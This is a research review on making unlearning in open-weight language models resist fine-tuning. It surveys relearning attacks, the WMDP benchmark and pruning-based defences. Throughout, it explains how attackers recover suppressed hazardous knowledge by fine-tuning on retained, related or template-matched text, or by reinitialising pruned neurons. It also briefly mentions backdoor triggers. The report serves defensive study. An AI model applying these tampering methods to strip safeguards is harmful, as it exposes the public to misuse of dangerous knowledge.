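# Four ways to make unlearning in language models resist fine-tuning: pruning, meta-learning, training under tampering and activation noising

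## Unlearning in open-weight models and the fine-tuning that undoes it

Machine unlearning in language models means trying to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model while leaving its other abilities intact. The usual motive is to prevent misuse. For example, a developer may want a model that can tutor a biology student but can't help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. If the developer publishes the model's weights (also called parameters), the billions of learned numbers that determine its output, anyone who has them can train the model further, and a little more training usually brings the removed knowledge back.

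An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a review of safeguards for such models, describes the control a developer gives up by releasing one. Filters on inputs and outputs can protect a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but a user with the weights can leave the filters out. The developer also cannot take back a release. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, it returned to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month at the time of the review. A lasting safeguard therefore has to be in the weights themselves and survive changes to them.

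Language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, when they learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, which they say is far less text than popular models of that size get. Post-training is all the training that follows, and it uses far less data. It includes teaching a model to follow instructions, to refuse some requests and, if the developer wants, to unlearn.

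Fine-tuning is the basic operation in post-training and in most attacks on it. It continues training a model from its existing weights on a comparatively small dataset. Each update, called a step, uses a group of examples called a batch. It computes the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the text, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. Full fine-tuning changes every weight, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added matrices, which takes less memory.

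### The unlearning objective

Most unlearning methods are themselves a kind of fine-tuning with an unusual objective. The developer collects a forget set, text that stands for the knowledge to be removed, and a retain set, text that stands for what must be kept. Training then looks for weights θ that minimise

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{forget}}(\theta; D_{\text{forget}}) + \lambda \, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta; D_{\text{retain}}).$$

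The forget term is low when the model does badly on the forget set. The simplest version, gradient ascent, reverses the sign of the ordinary prediction loss, so minimising the objective makes the model's predictions on that text worse. Prediction loss has no upper limit, so raising it without restraint can make training diverge. Other forget terms act on the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing text. RMU, a common baseline, pushes these activations towards a random vector.

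Without the retain term, a developer could overwrite the weights with noise and get a model that strongly resists tampering but is useless, as Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) observe in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Their retain term combines the ordinary prediction loss on retain text with the squared distance between the model's hidden states on that text and those of the starting model. The second part keeps the internal processing of harmless material from drifting far, even where the predictions still look right.

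The weight λ balances the two terms. If it is too small, the model loses general ability, and if it is too large, the model hardly forgets. λ has no natural value, and *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) lists balancing weights from 0.01 to 11 for eight unlearning methods, presumably because the methods' losses are on very different scales.

The retain set needs to be chosen as carefully as λ. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) describes a widely used pair of biology corpora, one containing text considered a proxy for dangerous information and the other containing text considered safe. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) instead pairs specialist papers with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. A general retain set like WikiText protects fluency and common knowledge but does little to protect undergraduate biology.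 This is why O'Brien and colleagues test high-school and college biology separately from everything else.

### Unlearning and refusal

Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests but does not try to remove the knowledge needed to answer them. Unlearning is meant to change the weights so that the model cannot answer correctly even when it does not refuse. An unlearned model might still agree to provide a recipe, which would be a failure of refusal, but it should get the recipe wrong. Tamirisa and colleagues treat the two as separate problems and score them separately. They measure unlearning by the model's errors on questions about the restricted subject, and refusal by how often jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a refusal) fail to produce harmful output.

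The distinction also affects which remedies are likely to work. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that keeping a subject out of the training data protects only against behaviour that depends on precise knowledge. A model needs no particular facts to be toxic or willing to comply, and it can learn to behave this way from very little data.

A low test score straight after unlearning is weak evidence that a method has removed knowledge rather than suppressed it. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) reports that instructions in the prompt lowered accuracy on every hazardous-knowledge test it tried, even though the weights were unchanged and the model still held the knowledge. Measuring how the model behaves after someone tries to recover the knowledge is more informative.

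### The attacker and the recovery time

Tampering is any change to a released model's weights or activations that its developer did not intend. Tamirisa and colleagues use a threat model typical of the field. The developer releases a safeguarded model, and the attacker then has unrestricted access to the weights but limited computing power, enough for perhaps 1,000 to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues reasonably exclude attackers who could use a significant fraction of the original pretraining compute, since they could train their own model without safeguards.

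Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so a defence can at best make the process laborious. They also point out that attackers can tamper with a model in many ways besides fine-tuning, such as pruning weights, storing them at lower precision, merging two models or manipulating activations directly. Companies routinely fine-tune open models on their own documents, and this can weaken a safeguard even when no one intends harm.

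The return of unlearned knowledge through fine-tuning is called relearning, and its speed is the natural measure of tamper resistance. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, give a formal definition. For released weights θ, an attack procedure A and a loss threshold ε, the recovery time is

$$\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta; A) = \min \{\, t : \mathbb{E}_A[L(\theta_t)] \le \epsilon \,\},$$

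where θ<sub>t</sub> stands for the weights after t steps of the attack, L is the loss on the target text that the attacker trains on, and the average is over the randomness in the attack. In words, it is the first step at which loss on the target text has fallen to the threshold. If that never happens, the recovery time is infinite.

The term A covers which parameters the attacker trains, the optimiser, the step-size rule and how examples are sampled, and a change in any of these can change the result. A guarantee against a family of attacks has to hold for the fastest one. A recovery time measured in an experiment is therefore only an upper limit on the recovery time the defence can guarantee, since a more skilful attacker may need fewer steps.

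The loss on the attacker's text can also fall because the model has learned that text without regaining the wider subject, so researchers check accuracy on held-out questions too. When Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned an unprotected model for 293 steps, its accuracy over three runs averaged 68.9% on the training questions and 60.0% on questions outside the training data.

### Steps, examples, tokens and compute

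Two defences can rank differently depending on whether their resistance to fine-tuning is measured in steps or in examples processed. Suppose one defence fails after 200 steps with 64 examples in each batch, and another after 800 steps with batches of four. The second lasted four times as many steps, but the first lasted through four times as many examples, 12,800 against 3,200. The two measures would always give the same ranking under one fixed attack on models of one size, but most of the published numbers come from different teams attacking different defences with different settings.

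O'Brien and colleagues tabulated the attacks in earlier work, which vary widely in length and batch size. Łucki and colleagues ran up to 3,000 steps with a single example per step. Qi and colleagues stopped at 1,000 steps but used batches of up to 64, so they may have processed about twenty times as much text. The table gives the maximum steps and maximum batch size separately, however, and the two may come from different runs. The step counts are also uncertain, since the table lists at most 500 steps for the attacks in Tamirisa and colleagues, who themselves describe resistance to attacks of up to 5,000.

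Examples are also an uneven unit, since one may be a single question and another a 2,048-token extract from a paper. Counting tokens corrects for length but does not distinguish fresh text from repeated text. The longest attack in O'Brien and colleagues took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, but it went through the same corpus twice. Compute also depends on model size, so the same number of tokens takes roughly ten times as much compute on a model with ten times the parameters. All of these counts miss some of an attacker's effort. They seldom include failed runs in search of a good learning rate, and the recovery time in Rosati and colleagues starts only after any preparation of the weights, which has to be counted separately.

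The most important unit depends on what limits the attacker. The number of distinct examples matters most when the attacker lacks hazardous text, although Casper and colleagues think it unclear whether obtaining data is much of an obstacle. A lack of money may not be much of a barrier either. Their review estimates that thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and the 10,000-step attack above took about 17 hours on two GPUs.

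### WMDP-Bio

Researchers cannot responsibly publish a test of how to build a biological weapon, so they test related knowledge instead. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions. The 1,273 questions on biosecurity form WMDP-Bio. They ask for expert knowledge close to hazardous work, such as viral vectors and reverse genetics, but are harmless in themselves. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores 25% on average. Developers hope to lower an unlearned model's score to about that level without changing its score on MMLU, a general test across 57 subjects.

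A model can score above the 25% floor without knowing the material. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They also gave three other language models the answer options without the questions, and all three chose correctly on the same 405 questions, nearly a third of the test. The remaining 868 questions depend more on knowledge than on test technique. In a second version of the test, the model never sees the options side by side, and the researchers compare the probability it assigns to each answer separately. Their unfiltered model scored 52.8% on the full test, 43.2% on the 868 questions and 36.3% on the second version.

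Those figures leave little room to distinguish knowledge from ignorance. On the harder multiple-choice set, that model scores only 18 points above chance, and a gain of a few points after an attack could reflect better handling of the format. The test also covers only factual recall, not laboratory skill or project planning.

### Four families and two budgets

This report covers four kinds of methods that try to make fine-tuning take longer to recover unlearned knowledge. Pruning deletes the weights or neurons that seem to carry the unwanted knowledge. Meta-learning searches for weights that will make any later training on the subject slow. Training under tampering runs a simulated attack during unlearning (the inner loop) and adjusts the model so that the safeguard still holds afterwards (the outer loop). Activation noising makes the model's internal representations of the text it should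 forget resemble noise, to leave little information that fine-tuning can use.

The grouping comes from one sentence in a review by Casper and colleagues, who use it to sort citations. Their list also includes training with specialised objectives and specially parameterised updates, and its categories overlap. The method of Tamirisa and colleagues is listed under both training under tampering and activation noising, and they say they also drew on meta-learning. A paper by Abdalla and colleagues is listed under both meta-learning and activation noising. It concerns image generators, as do several other examples on the list. Pruning has the least support. Of the two papers cited for it, one studies how language models relearn concepts after pruning, and the other presents a defence against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model. The four names are best read as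 ideas about what might slow relearning, and a single method can combine them.

All four methods belong to post-training, where a "small budget" can mean either the defence budget or the attack budget. The defence budget is the data and training steps the developer uses to make unlearning resistant, and the attack budget is what someone else later uses to restore the knowledge. Either can be small compared with pretraining. The 305-million-token attack used less than 0.1% of the tokens on which O'Brien and colleagues had pretrained the model, and Tamirisa and colleagues demonstrate their defence with a run of 750 outer-loop steps. If a safeguard "fails on a small budget", the attacker may have needed few steps to break it, or the developer may have used few steps to build it, and the developer can change only the second.

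## Why unlearned knowledge comes back so quickly

A model needs a very large corpus to learn biology, but after unlearning, a few hundred fine-tuning examples can restore most of what it lost. The usual explanation is that unlearning leaves the knowledge in the weights and only trains the model not to use it. Fine-tuning then only has to undo this suppression, which is a much smaller change than learning the subject again.

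### Hidden and removed knowledge

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give this idea an exact form. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose it had dated from 1949 instead, and the training text had said so. Unlearning has removed the fact if the final weights would be the same in both cases, apart from the randomness of training. If Y is the answer, θ the weights after the original training and U the unlearning procedure, the condition is

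$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0.$$

Here I is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity doesn't help you predict the other. If it is zero, nobody could do better than guess the answer, even by examining the weights. If the model stops giving the answer but the mutual information stays above zero, the knowledge is hidden. The definition only suits facts that can't be worked out from other facts, so it fits dates better than a skill like programming.

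Nobody can compute this quantity for billions of weights, so researchers instead fine-tune the model on some of the unlearned facts and test whether it recovers the others. It should recover them if unlearning hid all the facts in the same way, but not if unlearning removed them.

Researchers have different ideas about how unlearning suppresses knowledge, and these lead to different predictions about recovery. If unlearning leaves the associations between words intact, fine-tuning on text about a related subject should restore the knowledge. If it mainly suppresses sentence forms, fine-tuning on text of the same form should work even when the subject is different. If it barely changes the weights, ordinary training on retained data may be enough. And if one mechanism suppresses the whole forget set, developers could stop recovery from spreading through the set by building several separate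 mechanisms instead.

### Testing on facts that the attacker never sees

Deeb and Roger unlearned a set of facts in Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model, then fine-tuned it on 628 of them and tested it on 157 others. They used dates of twentieth-century events, groups of MMLU subjects, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. They compared RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and training on wrong answers, tuning each so that accuracy on retained material fell by no more than 5%. They tried six learning rates and kept the best result.

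They measured the recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after fine-tuning divided by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. It was at least 88% for every method on all three sets. The ratio slightly overstates the attack's success because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions and the unlearned one 53%, the recovery rate would be 88%, but the attack would have restored only 80% of the accuracy above chance, which would still mean that most of the knowledge had survived.

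The recovery is evidence of hidden knowledge because it extends to held-out facts, and the year of one event does not reveal the year of another. To check for leakage, Deeb and Roger invented people with random birthdays and fine-tuned a model that had not previously been trained on them. Its best score on held-out birthdays was 31.2%, against 25% for guessing. Practice with the question format might explain a gain of a few points, but not a return to nearly the original level. They could run this control only on the birthdays, because Llama had already learned the other facts in pretraining.

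Pressure to preserve general ability does not seem to explain the result either. Fine-tuning still brought back the held-out dates when RMU was applied so strongly that accuracy on retained material fell to 25%.

The birthdays were an exception. Deeb and Roger taught the model these by fine-tuning, then made it unlearn them. The recovery rate was below 35% for gradient ascent with a retain term and for training on wrong answers, but it was still high for RMU. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. This was only one dataset, but it is a reason for caution about TOFU, a popular unlearning test that fine-tunes a model on facts about invented authors before removing them. A method that does well on TOFU may do worse on knowledge from pretraining.

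The test can show that knowledge is hidden but not that it is gone, because if a model suppressed every fact separately, restoring some would leave the others suppressed. Deeb and Roger tried to build such a case. They trained birthdays into the first half of a model's layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half, while making the model keep other people's birthdays. The unlearned birthdays were still in the weights, so the model had to suppress them person by person. Accuracy on them fell to 35%, but fine-tuning quickly raised it to 83%. Fine-tuning can therefore get past fairly specific suppression, at least in this artificial case.

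### How closely related the text has to be

An attacker may not have any of the forgotten facts. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested whether fine-tuning on public text could still restore them. They took 15 WMDP questions, found online articles on the same subjects and had a GPT model write paragraphs of general background that did not answer any test question. Another language model then rated answers to 70 open-ended questions on a scale of 1 to 10. The average rating was 1.27 after unlearning by gradient ascent and 6.2 after fine-tuning on the background text.

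These ratings are weaker evidence than accuracy on held-out facts because they measure how relevant an answer is. On one influenza question, the original model scored 8 even though it declined to give instructions. The ratings show that fluent, relevant answers came back, but not how many were correct.

In a smaller experiment that isolates the effect, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on lists of common names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared repeatedly, then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair. Next they trained it on the same lists cut off after "Anthony", so it never saw "Mark" follow. As the model relearned to predict "Anthony", it also became more likely to continue with "Mark". When the original data contained seven copies of the pair, 17 steps of this training restored it in every test. With three copies, the pair returned in 23% of tests, and with one copy,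 in none. Unlearning had made both names less likely but had not removed the model's association between them.

Recovery depended heavily on the choice of text. English text ending in "Anthony" restored the pair every time, lists of women's names did so 20% of the time, and gibberish 9%. Japanese text ending in "Anthony" did no better than gibberish, so the name alone was not enough. Longer unlearning made recovery harder in tests on TOFU and Harry Potter. Results against RMU were mixed. The attack got the model to answer multiple-choice questions again, but not to complete sentences.

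Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that sentence form matters more than subject in bringing back unlearned knowledge. In an earlier benchmark, closely related text had restored the most knowledge, but the datasets differed in size, so some attacks got more training steps than others. When Yoon and colleagues gave every attack the same number of steps, most of the difference disappeared. In a Harry Potter test, even the Latin filler text "lorem ipsum" worked about as well as text about the books.

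They then unlearned ten TOFU authors and tried to recover their full names. One attack fine-tuned the model on other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other used questions that asked for full names in the same wording, but about different authors. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, the first attack recovered none of the names, while the second quickly recovered them. Unlearning had raised the loss on the stock phrase "The full name of the author is" more than on the names that followed it, so restoring the phrase was enough to recover the names. When Yoon and colleagues paraphrased the forget questions before unlearning, the loss rose about equally on the phrase and the names. After 50 steps of this unlearning, the names did not return, and the model also kept more of its other knowledge.

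The effect is probably exaggerated in TOFU, because its questions follow rigid templates and the model learns them by fine-tuning. The form of the text also doesn't easily explain the results of Deeb and Roger, who unlearned facts from plain sentences and recovered them with multiple-choice questions. Still, a developer with a repetitive forget set could easily paraphrase it.

### Training on retained data alone

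It is hard to tell which training text taught a language model a fact, or what the model would know without that text. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *From Dormant to Deleted* by using small image classifiers, which they could retrain from scratch. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and unlearned 500 aeroplane images. They chose unusual images because a network usually classifies a typical aeroplane correctly even without training on that picture.

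Several unlearning methods lowered accuracy on the forgotten images to around 50%, about the level of a network retrained without them. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned each network on the retained images alone. Accuracy on the forgotten images rose to nearly 100% in the unlearned networks but stayed near 50% in the retrained one. The retained images could not have taught the networks to classify the forgotten ones, or the retrained network would have improved too. Replacing the retained images with new photographs of the same kind weakened the recovery somewhat.

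They found two properties of the weights that helped to predict which methods would resist. One is the straight-line (L2) distance between the original weights θ<sub>P</sub> and the unlearned weights θ<sub>U</sub>. The other is linear mode connectivity, which they measured by testing networks along the line between the two,

$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_P + \alpha\,\theta_U, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

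The two sets of weights are connected if accuracy stays high all along the line, but a barrier of high loss separates them if accuracy collapses partway.

The vulnerable methods had moved the weights only a short way from the original network, with no barrier in between, while a barrier separated the retrained network from the original. This plausibly matters because the original weights already fit the retained images very well. Training on those images lowers the loss in small steps, and if the original weights are close by with no barrier in the way, those steps can lead back to them and restore the network's performance on the forgotten images.

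The distance the weights moved from the original model predicted resistance better than the presence of a barrier did. One method that Siddiqui and colleagues tested deliberately created a barrier but moved the weights relatively little, and it resisted less well than two methods that moved them farther. One of those two added random noise to every weight and then trained on the retained images, while the other included a term in the objective that rewarded distance from the original weights. The methods that resisted best also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images.

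Retained data can restore knowledge in language models too. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) used RMU to lower a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 58.3% to 47.9%. Fine-tuning on retained data alone raised accuracy to 55.2%.

However, distance predicted recovery poorly in their tests. Across 30 unlearned models, its rank correlation with the amount of forgotten material that an attack recovered was only -0.36, where -1 would mean that the attack always recovered less from models that had moved farther. A measure that is high when unlearning changes weights that matter more for forget text than for retain text did much better, at -0.78. It separates broad classes of method well but ranks similar methods less well.

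Their explanation comes from how fine-tuning updates a weight. In a layer that computes y = Wx, the gradient for a single weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i}\, x_j.$$

If retained text never activates input x<sub>j</sub>, the gradient for the weight on that input is zero, so training on that text cannot undo a change that unlearning made to the weight. The protection is weaker against an attacker who also has forget text, because training on it can activate the input and change the weight again. For developers, which weights to change therefore seems more important than how far to move them.

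### One shared mechanism or several

Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, suggest that ordinary unlearning creates a single inhibitor, a mechanism that suppresses the whole forget set. Fine-tuning on any part of the set switches off the inhibitor, and all the suppressed knowledge returns together. Their method tries to create several inhibitors by unlearning in stages. If the forget set has three parts, A, B and C, the developer first trains the model to unlearn A while keeping B and C, then to unlearn A and B while keeping C, and finally to unlearn all three. An attacker who fine-tunes the model on B should switch off the inhibitors that cover B but leave the one that covers only A.

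In a toy classifier, layered unlearning worked in only one direction. Relearning B restored accuracy on A to 93% after ordinary unlearning, but to only 30% after layered unlearning. Relearning A still restored accuracy on B almost completely. In a one-layer language model, layered unlearning gave some protection in both directions.

Qian and colleagues then applied the procedure with RMU to Zephyr-7B and tested it on WMDP. They fine-tuned the model on one part of the forget set, using either multiple-choice questions or raw text on the subject, and measured accuracy on the other parts.

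| Part relearned | Part tested | Questions: RMU | Questions: layered RMU | Raw text: RMU | Raw text: layered RMU |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | B | 41% | 40% | 45% | 49% |
| A | C | 45% | 50% | 49% | 54% |
| B | A | 41% | 31% | 48% | 44% |
| B | C | 46% | 50% | 48% | 54% |
| C | A | 43% | 26% | 50% | 36% |
| C | B | 39% | 34% | 44% | 42% |

Layering protected A well against an attacker who had only C, but an attacker who had A recovered more of C than with ordinary RMU. Averaged over the six rows, layering lowered accuracy by four points when the attacker used questions and by less than one point when the attacker used raw text. It worked better with SimNPO, a method related to gradient ascent, lowering average accuracy by about nine points under either attack.

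Separate inhibitors would produce the one-way pattern, which is hard to explain if unlearning always suppresses everything together. The evidence is still indirect, since nobody has located the inhibitors in a large model. The procedure also needs more computing and careful tuning at every stage, and the model has to tell every pair of parts apart, which becomes difficult as the number of parts grows. A developer using the procedure with RMU would presumably put the most dangerous material in A and hope that attackers could not find any of it.

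### What the four families would have to change

If most unlearning only hides knowledge, all four families of methods would have to change what the weights store as well as what the model outputs. Even that may not be enough, since Rosati and colleagues prove that removing information does not by itself guarantee slow relearning.

Pruning would have to delete the weights that store the knowledge, including any duplicate copies. Deleting only the weights that help the model express the knowledge would leave it stored, and fine-tuning could reconnect it. Chen and colleagues' results favour pruning weights that the model seldom uses on retained text, although an attacker with forget text could train those weights again.

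Meta-learning would need to find weights from which training on related or retained text does not lead back to the original solution. Preventing recovery in the first few steps of an attack would achieve little if the circuits that carry the knowledge were only inactive and a longer attack could reactivate them.

In training under tampering, the inner loop would need to include attacks that exploit hidden knowledge, such as fine-tuning on retained data or on unrelated text with the same sentence forms. The outer loop would need to test facts that the simulated attacker had not trained on. Siddiqui and colleagues tried the method of Tamirisa and colleagues on classifiers that had already been through unlearning, and it added no resistance to relearning. These classifiers were far smaller than the language models the method was designed for, so the result is only weak evidence of how well it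 works on language models.

Activation noising would have to change the weights that produce representations throughout the network, because noise added at one layer can leave the knowledge intact in earlier layers. RMU disturbs activations at a chosen layer, and Hu and colleagues found that their attack was much more effective when they knew which layer it was. Noise across many layers may not be enough either. Deeb and Roger attacked a model trained with RepNoise, which makes harmful representations resemble noise across a model's layers. After a wide search over learning rates and training lengths, they got its accuracy on held-out questions as high as the original model's after fine-tuning.

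## Pruning: deleting the parts that carry the knowledge

To make a model unlearn by pruning, developers look for the parts that matter much more for forget text than for retain text and set them to zero. These parts can be single weights or whole neurons. A neuron is one unit in a layer, with its own incoming and outgoing weights, and its activation is the number it produces for each token. Developers more often prune a model to make it smaller and cheaper to run, by deleting the parts that contribute least to its performance. For unlearning, they delete parts that the model uses mainly for the unwanted material.

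Pruning resists fine-tuning only if the knowledge is localised in parts that the rest of the model doesn't need, and if further training doesn't restore it.

### Scoring neurons

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, compare each neuron's activity on the two kinds of text. Most activations are close to zero most of the time, so they treat zero as a neuron's default and measure how far it departs from that. For a neuron n with activation z(d) on each item d in a dataset D, the measure they use most is the average absolute activation,

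$$I(D,n) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} |z(d)|.$$

The neuron's score is then

$$\text{Score}(n) = \frac{I(D_{\text{forget}},n)}{I(D_{\text{retain}},n) + \epsilon},$$

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero when a neuron is silent on retain text. Suppose ε is 0.01 and a layer has three neurons:

| Neuron | Activity on forget text | Activity on retain text | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
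| A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 2.86 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.01 | 2.50 |

A is pruned first. B is the most active on forget text, but it is kept because it is just as active on everything else. C is barely active on either kind of text, but it ranks close behind A because the score is a ratio. Without ε, C would score 5 and be pruned before A.

Pochinkov and Schoots focus on the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and which earlier research had linked to stored facts. To delete a neuron there, they set its incoming weights, outgoing weights and bias to zero. They delete 2% of the neurons at a time and recalculate the scores after each round, because when one part of a model is deleted, another sometimes takes over its task. This worked slightly better than deleting the same fraction all at once. The procedure needs no training, and all their experiments ran on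 a single consumer graphics card.

### Whether the knowledge is in one place

The main test was to remove programming ability. The forget set was code from GitHub, and the retain set was the Pile, a large collection of general text, with most of the code filtered out. In OPT-6.7B, a model from Meta, pruning could lower next-token accuracy on code by about 35% while lowering it by 5% on general text. When accuracy on code fell by 80%, accuracy on general text fell by about 20%. Some neurons clearly specialise, but few developers would release a model that had lost a fifth of its accuracy on ordinary text.

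Subjects that resemble each other were harder to separate. Pochinkov and Schoots had less success removing Python while keeping other programming languages than removing code while keeping general text. Hazardous biology is probably closer to the Python case, because it shares most of its vocabulary and background knowledge with the biology a developer wants to keep.

The way a developer pretrains a model also seems to affect how selectively pruning can remove an ability. The largest gap between accuracy lost on code and accuracy lost on general text was 59.6 percentage points in OPT-1.3B and 46.2 in Pythia-1.4B, a model of similar size. Meta trained OPT with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, while Pythia's developers did not use it. Pochinkov and Schoots expected dropout to spread each ability over more neurons and make it harder to remove. They now suspect it makes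 neurons more specialised, although the models also differ in other ways.

A fall in accuracy on code also doesn't show what the model lost. Pochinkov and Schoots acknowledge that pruning may have removed its knowledge of programming or only its ability to handle text laid out like code. In the second case, the knowledge would still be in the model but hidden.

More recent work gives a further reason to doubt that facts are localised enough for pruning to remove them. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) pruned single weights in models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. Deleting a tiny fraction of the weights greatly reduced harmful answers, with limited damage to general ability. When they tried the same technique on factual knowledge as a control, they could not separate the facts from the rest of the model. They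 also found that the weights behind harmful answers became easier to isolate as a model went through safety training. Facts learned in pretraining may never go through a comparable stage.

### What grows back

Pochinkov and Schoots expected pruning to be more likely than other methods to remove a behaviour rather than hide it. Because of the cost, they did not retrain their pruned models to check this.

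Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) ran such a test on small models in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*. They first trained the models to find names in text and label them as people, places, organisations or other entities. They then ranked all the neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, and zeroed the top half. Finally, they retrained the models with the original settings. The table gives results for DistilBERT, a model with 66 million parameters. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls when the model misses names or labels them wrongly, and an epoch is one pass through the training data.

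| Stage | F1, all names | F1, place names |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.959 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.049 |
| After 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.941 |
| After 8 epochs of retraining | 0.928 | 0.955 |

The concept came back in different layers. Before pruning, the last of DistilBERT's six layers held 22% of the neurons that responded most to place names, more than any other layer. After retraining, it held 9%, and layer 4 held the most, at 20%. The concept also moved to an earlier layer in DistilGPT2, another small model, while in GPT-2 it spread fairly evenly across layers. These shares come from ranking neurons against each other, so they show where the concept was strongest but not how much of it had returned.

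Neurons that took over the concept had often responded to something related before. One neuron in layer 5 of DistilBERT originally responded to words such as "Egyptian" and "Bronze". After two epochs of retraining, its strongest responses included "Maltese" and "Damascus", and after eight it responded to "Bronze" again as well. Lo and colleagues warn that the relationship is loose. If it holds, though, a developer could keep the concept from returning only by deleting related concepts too, many of them harmless.

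Lo and colleagues call the recovery rapid, but two epochs is a fairly long attack, roughly 3,750 steps with about 15,000 training sentences in batches of eight. The model had originally learned the task in three epochs, so relearning was not dramatically faster. Recovery may have come earlier, since the first score after pruning is from the two-epoch point. The experiment shows that pruning does not stop a model from relearning. But the retraining data could also have taught the task to a model that had never learned it, and without such a model for comparison, the experiment can't show how much the surviving knowledge helped.

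A control with random pruning raises another doubt. In DistilGPT2, deleting the half of the neurons ranked most responsive to place names lowered F1 only from 0.434 to 0.385, while deleting a random half lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. After two epochs of retraining, F1 was 0.454 with targeted pruning and 0.330 with random pruning. Lo and colleagues attribute the faster recovery to the kind of neurons removed. A simpler explanation is that targeted pruning did less damage. If a random half of the neurons mattered more to the task than the top-ranked half, the ranking missed many neurons that the model relied on.

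Casper and colleagues cite this paper as an example of pruning for tamper resistance, but it proposes no defence and is mainly evidence that pruning does not last. They also cite *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025), which tests pruning as a way to remove a planted behaviour. In one test, a hidden trigger changed the model's classification 41.7% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.7% of the time with the help of gradient-based pruning. We can infer little from this about how well pruning holds up against someone trying to restore lost knowledge.

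In newer work, Orgad and colleagues pruned much larger models. Fine-tuning on a small set of harmful examples largely restored the pruned behaviour, and they conclude that much of the underlying knowledge had survived. Recovery was incomplete, since some answers looked like harmful responses but had no usable content. Pruning also gave some protection against accidental damage from fine-tuning on ordinary instructions. The pruned models produced less harmful material afterwards than the unpruned ones, although the advantage was much smaller in the largest model than in the smallest.

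### Training the zeroed weights again

Someone who holds the weights does not have to leave the deleted ones at zero. Developers specify a deletion with a mask m, which is 1 for every weight they delete and 0 for the others. If θ stands for the original weights, the released ones are

$$\theta' = (1 - m) \odot \theta,$$

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The zeros in the released file are ordinary numbers, and fine-tuning can change them like any others. The mask therefore only sets the point from which an attack starts.

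A layer with two weights is enough to show the effect. Let the output be y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = 0.8 and inputs of 1 and 2. The output is 2.1. Deleting w₂ reduces it to 0.5. An attacker now trains the layer to produce 2.1 again, using half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1. The gradient for the deleted weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2} = (y - 2.1)\,x_2 = (0.5 - 2.1) \times 2 = -3.2,$$

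so the first step moves w₂ from 0 to 0.32. The same step moves w₁ from 0.5 to 0.66, and the output rises to 1.3. One step has recovered half of what pruning removed, and each further step halves the remaining gap. The weights settle near 0.82 and 0.64 instead of their original values, but the output for this input is the same as before.

Keeping w₂ at zero would not stop the recovery either. Training w₁ alone closes a tenth of the remaining gap at each step, so recovering half the loss takes seven steps instead of one. A single weight could not compensate like this for many different inputs at once, but a large network has many surviving weights. This fits Lo and colleagues' finding that the concept reappeared in the neurons that remained.

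If pruning deletes an entire neuron by setting its bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights to zero, the neuron's activation is zero in the usual designs, so the outgoing weights receive no gradient. The incoming weights receive none either, because the error signal reaches them only through the outgoing weights. Plain fine-tuning therefore leaves the neuron dead. An attacker can get around this by replacing the zeros with small random numbers before training, which takes almost no effort. The rest of the network can also relearn the material without that neuron.

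The zeros left by pruning may even help an attacker. In *Roots Beneath the Cut*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that the positions of pruned weights in image-generating diffusion models leak information about what a developer erased.

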